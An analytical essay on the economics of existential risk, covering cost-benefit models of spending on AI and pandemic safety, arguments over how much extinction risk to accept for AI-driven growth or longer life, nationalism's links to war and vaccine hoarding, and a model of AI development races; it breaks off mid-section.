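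His full model covers ten years and a one-off extinction risk of 1 percent. Half of that risk remains however much society spends. The rest halves each time society spends a full year's GDP on reducing it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is very small or spending reduces it too little.

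These shares look too high even on Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs more than one and a half years' GDP, but he values removing all the avoidable risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. In his March 2025 draft, he seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar in his baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and a purely selfish society should spend nothing. At an extinction risk of 5 percent, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth. Heavy spending is therefore justified on selfish grounds only if the risk is well above 1 percent or the measures work better than he assumes.

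In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on measures such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They think this would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

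Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. Those lives are worth $646 billion at a cautious $7 million each, after a steep discount because the benefit may come ten years after the cost. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

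The weakest number is the estimated fall in risk, which rests on their judgement. On the cautious assumptions, the package would still pay for itself if it cut the risk by just over 0.06 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,600. They also point out a political advantage of arguing from self-interest. A government that put overwhelming weight on future generations might demand sacrifices that voters would never accept. They expect a package like this one, which asks people to pay for their own protection, to achieve almost as much.

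### Leaving the cost to others

Because safety is a global public good, a selfish country may refuse to pay for it even when the global benefits far exceed the cost. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and produces $1 trillion in benefits, shared equally among the world's people. A country with 4 percent of the world's population would get $40 billion in benefits, so it would lose $60 billion if it paid for the measure alone. It would pay alone only for measures whose global benefits are at least 25 times their cost.

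If all countries shared the bill by population, this country would pay $4 billion and still get its $40 billion. But it would do even better if only the others paid. Each country can reason the same way, so a plan that benefits everybody may fail without an agreement.

Having more countries does not necessarily increase total spending on safety. Suppose that once the world has spent $10 billion, the next $1 billion brings it $10 billion in benefits, and that this return falls in inverse proportion to total spending. The world should then spend $100 billion, the point at which another $1 billion brings only $1 billion in benefits. A selfish country that receives 4 percent of the benefits would, acting alone, stop at $4 billion. Twenty-five such countries would still spend only $4 billion in total, because each would spend less as the others spent more.

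Although the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's people, Shulman and Thornley's package passes the cost-benefit test on American benefits alone. They contrast it with a measure that would reduce the risk by the same amount but cost $1 trillion. On their cautious figures, that measure would be too expensive for the United States to fund alone, but a coalition of countries could share the cost and gain more than it spent. Free-riding can explain why nobody pays for the trillion-dollar measure, but not why the American government has neglected cheaper ones that would benefit its own citizens.

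Asteroid defence shows the same neglect. In 2022, NASA's DART mission struck a harmless asteroid and changed its path. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates what American spending on asteroid defence implies about the value of a life. Chevalier guesses that American efforts have halved the risk of a devastating impact, which lowers each American's chance of being killed by an asteroid over ten years by about 12 in a million. That is equivalent to saving roughly 4,000 lives for about $3 billion, or $750,000 per life. The benchmark in Jones's calculation, adjusted for the ten years that pass, is $7.5 million.

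The estimate is rough, and a low average cost per life does not prove that the government should spend more, because further spending might achieve much less than past spending did. But the public seems to want this protection. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of American adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA should not do it at all.

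Free-riding probably isn't the main explanation, since the calculation counts only American lives. Even a selfish American government should have been willing to pay up to ten times as much for each of them. It also couldn't reasonably expect others to do the work instead, because Europe spends about half as much per person and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, or that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. In either case, people could care a great deal about their own safety and still tolerate a government that does little about a catastrophe.

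AI gives countries stronger reasons to leave safety to others. Chevalier notes that nobody makes much money by refusing to deflect an asteroid, but developing AI brings large immediate profits. If rich countries pay for safety research, others can use the results for free. If rich countries restrict AI development, poorer countries may speed up theirs, because they have more to gain from extra income. Companies have a similar incentive, since they keep much of the profit from a risky system and bear little of the harm. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

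### Gambling for growth

People who value their own survival may still risk it in return for something else. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI system that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries an illustrative 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. He asks how long a society should run the system before switching it off and living on what it has gained.

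Another year of use raises consumption by 10 percent but reduces everyone's expected future by 1 percent. This gamble is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, the ratio is now about six. How long the gamble remains worthwhile depends on how fast the value of life rises with wealth, which depends on gamma, the curvature of utility.

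If gamma is 1 (log utility), the value of life rises so slowly that it reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is about one in three. If gamma is 2, the value of life is $7c-1$, where $c$ is consumption relative to today's. It reaches ten when consumption is 57 percent higher, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. If gamma is 3, the society accepts a risk of about 2 percent.

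A small change in the annual risk can matter as much as gamma. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the society should stop using the system when a year of life is worth five times consumption. A year of life is already worth six times consumption, so even a society with log utility should never switch the system on.

Jones also considers a one-off risk when AI first arrives. With a gamma of 2, a society would accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to about 7 percent, because utility has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the society would accept a 29 percent risk for the same growth. With a gamma of 3, it would accept 26.5 percent. These limits are higher because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and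 because they are measured in the same units as the risk.

In this model, concern for the future makes people more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others, so unselfish people can also favour a dangerous gamble. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen life, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent when gamma is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too. In Jones's illustration, a million people are born every year, and doubling their lifespan doubles the population from 100 million to 200 million. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept almost an even chance of extinction to double the population this way.

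*The Economics of p(doom)* gives an even wider range of answers. Its planner can have 30 percent annual growth if humanity survives the arrival of an AI that takes over the economy. With log utility and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. With a gamma of 1.5, the limit is 0.28 percent.

The lower figure depends heavily on an assumption about how valuable life already is. The paper's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what would make life barely worth living. With a gamma of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones puts it at six, and with that value the same formulas give a limit of about 16 percent. Curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but much less so than the published figure implies.

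A planner who accepts a large risk may still place a high value on safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the planner with log utility who would accept a 45 percent risk for rapid growth would also give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk. Such a planner would launch the system if it could not be made safer, but would give up much of its consumption to make it safer if that were possible.

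These models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a random 10 percent of people. To a selfish person they are the same, since their own chance of dying is 10 percent either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. More evidence about how people view risks to themselves, such as the wages they demand for dangerous work, would not settle how much worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* mentions an evolutionary reason for the difference. A family or species can make up for individual deaths by having more children, but extinction leaves nobody to have them.

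### Gambling for a longer life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the selfish case for taking a very large risk. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. A superintelligent AI that worked as intended might cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

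$$(1-x)\cdot 1400>40,$$

that is, when $x$ is below about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

The calculation assumes that people must launch the AI immediately or never, with no chance to make it safer first. It values the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. It assumes that the AI will certainly cure ageing if it does not kill everyone, and that nothing else will cure it. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall from 97 to 33 percent.

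Bostrom's fuller models let people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting also has a cost, because about 2.5 percent of people die each year in his model before they can benefit. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r},$$

where $m_0$ is the present death rate (1 in 40), $m_1$ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and $r$ is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk is 50 percent today, this gives the following results:

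| Fall in the risk each year | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | now | 50% |
| 10% | after 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | after 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | after 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, people die while waiting for almost no benefit, and if it is very fast, most of the benefit comes early. A 19 percent chance of killing everyone is still an enormous risk, and accepting it follows from valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years.

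Discounting future years at 3 percent generally lengthens the best wait, and so does assuming that people value each extra year of life less than the one before. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself. Many versions of his model therefore favour building such a system quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. If researchers can also test it during the pause, the best plan is to launch only if the results are good enough, rather than on a fixed date.

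Other ways of extending life would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would now. People who want to live longer without risking everyone's death therefore have a strong reason to fund research on ageing.

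Self-interest also favors different launch dates for different people. Old and ill people may die before a cautious launch, so an early one suits them better, while healthy young people can wait. Poor people have more to gain from new wealth and less to lose, a point Jones also makes. Using a single life expectancy for the whole world hides these conflicts, and a government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would have a reason to launch sooner.

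In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that people care about more than the length and pleasantness of their own lives. Many also want humanity to continue after they are gone. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people alive now, and he suggests that it roughly cancels out because the old and the young care about each other. A wish for humanity to survive does not cancel out like this. Haggstrom guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, but Bostrom's calculation is not based on evidence of people's preferences about such a gamble either.

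Haggstrom's other main objection is about consent. A patient with heart disease can decide whether to have surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. He thinks a solid majority of people should have to agree first, but not everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. This objection holds even if the calculation correctly describes what is good for most people.

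A footnote by Bostrom shows how much the simple formula leaves out. He lets $x$ stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of the population expected to die. Under the formula, a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people is then worthwhile if the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years, because the average is 42 years of life per person, compared with 40 without the launch. Few people would consider that worthwhile for humanity, though anyone who did not know which group they would be in would gain two years on average.

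Bostrom says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he leaves the question of future generations to later work. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Haggstrom worries that policymakers may remember the numbers and forget the warnings. Even so, the calculation shows that concern for existing people cannot be relied on to rule out a large existential risk when the reward is a much longer life.

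### Are people becoming more selfish?

The best evidence on cooperation does not show a long rise in selfishness, which would be a concern if selfishness makes people less willing to pay for public goods. In *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (2022), Yuan and colleagues combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants, and found that cooperation rose slightly. The studies used games in which each person could keep money or contribute it to a group, much as countries decide whether to pay for global safety.

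Most of these experiments involved students playing for small sums, so they are weak evidence of how a finance ministry will behave. But they do count against the idea that Americans have become steadily less willing to help strangers. However, the share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018. Lower trust could matter even if people are no more selfish, because someone willing to pay a fair share may refuse if they expect everyone else to cheat.

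Individualism has risen in most of the world. Santos, Varnum and Grossmann (2017), in *Global Increases in Individualism*, studied 78 countries over about half a century and found an overall rise of around 12 percent. Their measures include how many people live alone and whether parents want children to learn independence. Neither measures selfishness, since someone who lives alone may be more generous to strangers than someone devoted to an extended family. Yuan and colleagues found that cooperation rose as more Americans lived alone, although this doesn't show that one caused the other.

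### When a few people decide for everyone

The average person's attitude to risk may matter less than that of the people who control dangerous technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to deploy the most powerful systems. Their careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk, and competition may push them to take more of it. In the paper's model, lowering the planner's risk aversion (gamma) from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 0.28 percent to 45 percent. A few leaders could therefore accept a risk of extinction that nearly everyone else would refuse.

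Such people need not be indifferent to harm. Haggstrom worries more about ambition and a sense of mission, which could lead an AI executive to act without asking anyone else. Honest mistakes can have the same result because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. If ten companies all want to avoid a catastrophe but one wrongly believes its system is safe, that company launches.

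David Althaus and Tobias Baumann address deliberate cruelty and indifference in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020). They call people "malevolent" if they have high levels of traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and manipulativeness, and cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as probable examples. They argue that such people are more likely than others to seek power, and that advanced technology could let one of them do far more damage or rule for far longer. They recommend research on tests of malevolence that a clever person cannot fake, and on institutions that keep such people out of power.

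Even an entirely selfish dictator normally wants to survive, which gives him a reason to avoid nuclear war. That reason weakens if he expects to die anyway. A ruler who thinks his enemies will almost certainly kill him if he surrenders may prefer a war he has an even chance of surviving, whatever it does to everyone else. An elderly ruler might also accept a dangerous AI launch because the AI could extend his life and he has less time to wait for a safer launch.

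There is some evidence that leaders' personalities affect war. John Harden's *Looking Like a Winner* (2023) compared the 19 American presidents from William McKinley to George W. Bush, using personality ratings by historians and biographers. The eight who scored above average for narcissism spent an average of 613 days at war, compared with 136 days for the other eleven. Harden thinks narcissistic leaders find it harder to end a war unless the outcome makes them look good.

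Nineteen presidents are a small sample, and the narcissistic group includes Franklin Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, so the Second World War and Vietnam probably account for most of the difference. Few people would attribute the length of the Second World War to Roosevelt's narcissism. The raters also knew how each presidency had turned out, which may have influenced their judgements. None of these presidents started a nuclear war, and the study cannot show how a narcissistic leader would behave when close to one. The argument for keeping such people away from the most dangerous weapons depends more on how much harm one leader could do than on any reliable estimate of how often personality causes wars.

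## Nationalism, war and cooperation between countries

Many nationalists make large personal sacrifices for their nation. This can make them better than egoists at contributing to what their country needs, but more dangerous to people outside it. A soldier who volunteers to die for his country acts unselfishly, but he may help to fight a war that a more selfish person would have avoided.

### Attachment and superiority

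People can love their country without believing it is better than others. Psychologists often call this attachment patriotism and reserve "nationalism" for the belief in superiority. Pinto (2024), in *Sports nationalism and xenophobia*, doubts that the two are separate and argues that people move between an inclusive national mood and a hostile one. In Germany between 2014 and 2018, attacks on immigrants rose in the days after the national football team lost and fell after it won, although few people could have changed their ideology that quickly.

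In *Nationalisms in International Politics* (2022), the political scientist Kathleen Powers looks at what people think members of a nation owe one another, as well as how strongly they feel about it. Some nationalists want unity and see the nation as something like a family, whose members should be alike. Others want equality and see their compatriots more as friends who treat each other fairly and return favours. Powers expects the second group to treat foreigners just as fairly.

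Her experiments with Americans support this. Henshall reports in *Shades of red, white and blue* that unity nationalism made people see greater threats and support disproportionate force, while equality nationalism made them less militaristic. In surveys from the European Union, equality, but not unity, increased support for European cooperation. Politicians can appeal to either. After the San Bernardino attack in 2015, President Obama reminded Americans that their country was founded on equality, to discourage them from blaming foreigners in general. President Bush's speech after September 11 set the civilised against "evildoers".

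E-International Relations' *Review* of the book objects that this looks much like the old contrast between civic and ethnic nationalism. It also notes that Powers tests only two of the four kinds of relationship in the psychological theory she borrows. One that she leaves out is hierarchy, in which people accept that some rank above others. That omission matters for great powers, because a country that expects to lead its region may be dangerous even if its citizens feel equal to one another. The experiments also record what people say about imaginary crises, and governments may act differently in real ones.

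### How nationalism could lead to war

Van Evera (1994), in *Hypotheses on Nationalism and War*, complained that most writers assumed that nationalism causes war. He offered explanations, which he called unproven. He argued that a nationalist movement is most dangerous if it has no state of its own, wants to annex foreign land where its people live, claims a right to rule other nations, or mistreats minorities. A movement with none of these features may pose little danger.

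The claim about land has held up fairly well. A nation whose members live partly abroad can accept the separation, invite them home or seize the territory they live in. In 1994, about 24 million Russians, or 17 percent of the total, lived in the other former Soviet republics, and Van Evera warned that a new Russian nationalism might try to take them back by force. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and President Putin justified both partly as protecting Russians and Russian speakers. Van Evera had also thought Russia's military superiority might let it take a relaxed attitude, but this proved too hopeful. A study based on historical maps, described on Cambridge University Press's blog, also found that over two centuries states tended to expand if their dominant group had kin abroad.

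Nationalists also tell myths about their own nation and its rivals. Some myths glorify the nation, such as a 1948 Soviet school textbook's claim that Russians invented the telegraph and the aeroplane. Others deny the nation's crimes or falsely blame foreigners. German textbooks of the 1920s did both, declaring Germany innocent of starting the First World War and accusing Russia, France and England of wanting it.

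Van Evera explains how such myths could cause a war. If people sincerely believe that their country has done nothing wrong, they take a neighbour's complaints for malice and respond with hostility, which the neighbour takes as further proof of bad intentions. Myths of superiority can also persuade a government that it would win a war easily. He thinks the riskiest governments are those that need some popular support but represent only a narrow elite, because they have the most to gain from spreading myths. A free press and independent historians make myths harder to spread, provided they see challenging them as their job.

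Nationalism can also make it hard for leaders to back down. *The Violent Consequences of the Nation* (Schrock-Jacobson, 2012) describes "nationalist bidding wars", in which politicians try to outdo one another. A leader who has promised never to give up an island cannot easily trade it away, even if a compromise would benefit the country. *Dangerous Days* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2017) adds that national celebrations give hawkish leaders a chance to win support for a confrontation and put pressure on leaders who would rather avoid one.

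He gives an example from August 2016, when Pakistan's prime minister dedicated his Independence Day speech to the "freedom of Kashmir" from Indian rule. The next day, India's Independence Day, Prime Minister Narendra Modi criticised Pakistan's military operations in the province of Baluchistan. Protesters there burned Indian flags. On Afghanistan's Independence Day four days later, Afghans who were angry about those protests stormed a border gate and burned a Pakistani flag. Pakistan closed the crossing for almost two weeks, until it received a written apology. Afghanistan expelled 250 Pakistani workers. Nobody had planned this, and it damaged trade between Pakistan and Afghanistan, although the original quarrel over Kashmir was between Pakistan and India.

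### World Cups and national days

Schrock-Jacobson collected data on nationalism in states from 1816 to 1997 and found that it significantly increased the chance that a state would start a war, and that some kinds of nationalism were more dangerous than others. Gruffydd-Jones objects that the prospect of war may instead increase nationalism. Leaders who expect a war try to rally the public, and citizens become more patriotic as tension rises, so nationalism could increase before a war without helping to cause it.

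To get around this problem, Andrew Bertoli looked for surges of nationalism unrelated to international tension. He used qualification for the football World Cup between 1958 and 2010. When one country qualifies by finishing a single point ahead of another, the difference is largely luck. Bertoli compared countries that had barely qualified with countries that had narrowly missed out, 142 in all. The two groups had been about equally aggressive beforehand and were similar in wealth, population and politics.

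The countries that went to the World Cup then started many more militarised disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force against another, than those that had not qualified. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. Their actions were also more serious, with a median of 15 on a scale from 1 (a threat of force) to 20 (the start of a war), compared with 11 for the others. In the two years after the tournament, 72 percent of the disputes they started were attempts to change the status quo, compared with 54 percent for the others. Bertoli also compared 78 countries that had just made or just missed regional championships, and found a similar rise in aggression among those that had made them.

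Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017) reports that the result came from countries where football is the favourite sport, as one would expect if excitement about the team caused it. It also reports that disputes between countries that had played each other at the World Cup rose from 9 to 21, but this is weaker evidence than the main result because it compares the same pairs before and after the tournament, not with pairs that narrowly avoided a match. Gruffydd-Jones also doubts that football can represent nationalism in general, since fights between fans can grow into diplomatic rows in a way that has no equivalent elsewhere.

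His own study uses national days, which usually fall on the same date every year whether or not a country is close to war. He chose one for each country and compared its date with the timing of militarised disputes from 1992 to 2010. The odds of a new dispute were about 25 percent higher in the 30 days after a national day than at other times, and 27 percent higher over 60 days. After 90 days, the increase was small and uncertain. For states that wanted to change the status quo, the odds were 49 percent higher over 60 days. Holidays with no national meaning, such as May Day, had no significant effect, so time off to protest probably isn't the only explanation.

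Ko (2018), in *Article Review 92*, notes that Gruffydd-Jones treated every day in every country as a separate observation, which gave him over a million observations and made it easier to find statistically significant results. Gruffydd-Jones shows that disputes cluster after national days, but governments may choose those weeks for confrontations they would have started anyway. He suspects that North Korea timed some of its nuclear tests this way. If national days only move disputes from one month to another, they do not make the year as a whole more dangerous. Bertoli's study is less open to this objection because it compares different countries, though a World Cup could also bring forward some disputes from later years.

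The two studies disagree about which governments nationalism affects most. Bertoli found a larger effect in non-democracies, which have often used sport to build support for aggressive policies. Gruffydd-Jones found the most consistent effect in established democracies, where leaders have more reason to fear voters and the press. So it is still unclear whether leaders mostly exploit nationalism or give in to it.

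### From disputes to great-power war

Most militarised disputes end without a war, and none has ended in a nuclear exchange. Bertoli studied disputes because wars are too rare for most statistical tests. Schrock-Jacobson studied wars, but her data go back to 1816, and for most of that period no country had nuclear weapons. Leaders who would risk a border clash to please the public might be much more careful with a rival that could destroy their capital.

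The 2012 dispute between China and Japan over the Senkaku islands, which China calls the Diaoyu, gives some support for this. Chinese anger peaked around the anniversary of Japan's 1931 invasion of Manchuria. Ko points out that the Chinese government then cut back news coverage of the dispute and began to disperse protesters, and no fighting followed. Gruffydd-Jones agrees that a surge of nationalism does not automatically lead to war. But a leader who already wants a confrontation will find such protests useful and have no reason to restrain them.

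Even if leaders usually show restraint, more crises mean more chances for a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that two nuclear powers have ten crises in a decade and that each carries a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war. The total risk is about 1 percent. If nationalism caused three more crises of the same kind, the risk would rise to about 1.3 percent. The extra crises might be less serious than the others, but Gruffydd-Jones provides some evidence against this, finding that disputes soon after national days were slightly more violent than average. None of that evidence comes from crises between nuclear powers.

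History as a whole does not show that nationalism makes wars more frequent. According to an essay published by Oxford University Press, there were fewer wars between states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the age of nationalism, than before. Van Evera suggests that nationalism could sometimes make wars less frequent because conquerors find it hard to rule people determined to govern themselves. Strong states therefore have less to gain from expanding and less to fear from their rivals' expansion. The American diplomat George Kennan took a fairly calm view of the Soviet Union partly because he expected local nationalism to limit its empire.

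For existential risk, however, the size of the largest wars matters more than the number of small ones. *Testing Clausewitz* (Cederman, Warren and Sornette, 2011) links nationalism to the greater severity of wars after the French Revolution, when governments began to raise mass armies by appealing to the nation. Fewer but larger wars could leave humanity worse off. Mass recruitment may matter less in a nuclear war, which a government could fight within hours without enlisting millions of citizens. Nationalism could still help cause the crisis that leads to such a war, and it may also encourage countries to compete in developing dangerous technologies.

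### Keeping vaccines at home

Nationalism can do harm without any threat of violence, because it makes countries less willing to help each other. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received two doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, while in many poor countries hardly anyone had. Some rich countries were vaccinating children, who were rarely in danger from the disease, while old people and nurses elsewhere were still waiting for a first dose.

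*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore et al., 2022) estimates how many deaths countries could have prevented by sharing vaccines according to need instead of wealth. In its epidemic model, fitted to data from 152 countries, sharing prevents about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. It prevents up to 3.8 million if rich countries also keep restrictions, such as limits on gatherings, for longer to make up for having fewer doses.

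The larger figure reflects more than hoarding, since much of the difference comes from the longer restrictions. Both figures depend on poor countries using the extra doses quickly, although some lacked refrigerators and health workers, and many people distrusted the vaccines. They also depend on the vaccine supply being the same if doses were shared. Rich governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, partly to get them first. If they had expected to share equally, they might have ordered less, and companies might have built fewer factories.

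A government can hoard vaccines because it gives its own citizens extra weight, even if it doesn't dislike foreigners or think them inferior. Suppose a dose would lower the risk of death by 1 in 1,000 for an old person abroad, or by 1 in 100,000 for a child at home. A government that gives the dose to the child is treating a life at home as worth at least 100 lives abroad. Equality nationalism might not help much, because citizens who treat one another fairly may still agree that their own country comes first.

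Covid-19 was nowhere near an existential catastrophe. In a far deadlier pandemic, governments would have more reason to keep whatever protects their own people, and some would probably block exports of masks, drugs and vaccine ingredients. Those restrictions could slow production everywhere, since few countries make everything they need. But a disease that threatened to kill most of humanity would also give rich countries a stronger selfish reason to stop it abroad before it reached them.

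Milder forms of rivalry may also reduce cooperation. Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018) reports that playing each other in the group stage of a World Cup made two countries 12 percent more likely to see their trade fall, or 17 percent if football was the most popular sport in both. A fall in trade during a tournament is minor, but it suggests that competition can do harm even between countries that are not enemies.

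### What a nation can do for its members

Nationalism can also reduce conflict by giving people from different ethnic groups something in common. Edward Miguel's *Tribe or Nation?* (2004) compares two nearby rural districts, one in Kenya and one in Tanzania, that had similar geography and a similar mix of peoples but were divided by a colonial border. After independence, Tanzania's government promoted Swahili as a common language, taught children to think of themselves as Tanzanians and abolished the position of tribal chief. Kenya did much less of this, and its politicians often favoured their own ethnic groups.

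In the Kenyan district, communities of average ethnic diversity had about 25 percent less local funding for schools than communities with a single ethnic group. In the Tanzanian district, the difference was close to zero. Miguel concluded that building a nation had made people more willing to pay for things that would also benefit other groups. The comparison covers only two districts, and the countries differed in other ways. Tanzania, for example, had a socialist government and no ethnic group large enough to dominate the others. Still, the result suggests that national loyalty can do more than turn people against foreigners.

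Football gives similar evidence. In 2005, during a civil war, Ivory Coast qualified for its first World Cup, and the striker Didier Drogba begged his compatriots to lay down their weapons. *Building Nations through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2020) tested whether national teams' successes reduce ethnic division and violence across sub-Saharan Africa. People interviewed just after their national team won were less likely to put their ethnic identity first, and trusted other ethnic groups more, than people interviewed just before. Countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations also had less violence at home over the next six months than countries that narrowly failed to qualify.

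The Africa Cup of Nations was also one of the regional championships in Bertoli's data, where countries that had narrowly qualified became more aggressive towards other states. Pinto suggests that national football may bring unity but also increase hostility to foreigners. In a small country with a history of ethnic violence, the benefit could far outweigh the harm. The hostility is more dangerous in a great power, because a conflict with another great power could kill far more people than most civil wars. But great powers also need some national unity, because a nuclear state that broke up in a civil war might lose control of its weapons.

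National loyalty may also make people more willing to pay for safety. Someone who cares about every fellow citizen has a reason to contribute voluntarily to a national programme of pandemic defence, while a pure egoist has almost none. The benefits to Americans alone would justify the cost of the measures that Shulman and Thornley propose, so American nationalists could support all of them. They would have less reason to support measures that mostly benefit other countries, and a wider loyalty would be most useful for those.

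### Identifying with all humanity

In *All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (2012), the psychologist Sam McFarland and colleagues developed a measure of identification with all humanity, a feeling close to cosmopolitanism. They asked people how close they felt to their community, their country and all human beings, how much they cared about each, and how much they wanted to help when any of them were in need. The score is based on the answers about all human beings.

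People with high scores were less prejudiced against other groups, cared more about human rights abroad and knew more about humanitarian problems. They were also more willing to give money to international relief, and came closer to valuing the lives of foreigners and compatriots equally. Members of human rights organisations scored higher than the general public. The scale predicted several of these things even after McFarland and colleagues allowed for ethnocentrism, so it measures more than a lack of prejudice. But most of this evidence comes from questionnaires answered by ordinary Americans. It does not show that the feeling causes the generosity, or that a president with a high score would behave differently in a nuclear crisis.

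Global identity looks common in surveys. In a 2016 GlobeScan poll for the BBC in 18 countries, 51 percent of people said they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country, and 43 percent disagreed. The figure was 71 percent in China and 30 percent in Germany, though few observers would call China the less nationalistic of the two. Many people may agree because they like to travel or do business abroad, without wanting their government to give up anything for foreigners. McFarland's questions about helping people in need are a better test, although people who express concern may still be unwilling to share a scarce vaccine.

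Weakening national identity would not necessarily strengthen a global one. In McFarland's studies, people who identified strongly with humanity tended to identify with their country as well. Someone who loses interest in the nation may turn to a religion, a region, an ethnic group or private life. In the Kenyan district Miguel studied, weak national identity accompanied stronger ethnic division, not concern for humanity.

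A wider identity can also have the faults of a narrow one. According to E-International Relations, Powers found that identities larger than the nation can create hostility towards smaller groups within them if they stress unity too much. A movement that demanded loyalty to humanity and treated every local attachment as treason could make enemies of the people it hoped to include.

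## National rivalry in races to build dangerous technology

A country that fears or dislikes a rival may take greater risks to get a powerful technology first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. The model was designed for AI, but it applies to any race in which finishing first matters a great deal and careless work can cause a disaster.

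### Trading safety for speed

In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

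Teams' skill levels are spread evenly between 0 and $\mu$. If $\mu$ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety, but if $\mu$ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilled one.

A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In equilibrium these effects balance, and no team can do better by changing its own safety level. Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. With $n$ teams, each one chooses

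$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}\quad\text{if } \mu<en,\qquad s=1\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

With two teams, a mu of 1 and an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one team cut its safety by another percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by one point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and in those cases the cut would make a disaster one point more likely, so it would lose the same 0.005.

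If enmity is 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. At 0.75, the risk is 33 percent. But lowering enmity does not always remove the risk. If mu is 0.5, which gives recklessness a bigger advantage, the risk is 75 percent at an enmity of 1 and still 50 percent at an enmity of 0.5.

The two hostile teams gain nothing by both cutting corners equally, because each still wins half the time. Both would be better off if they could agree on complete safety and trust each other to keep to it.

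### More teams and more information

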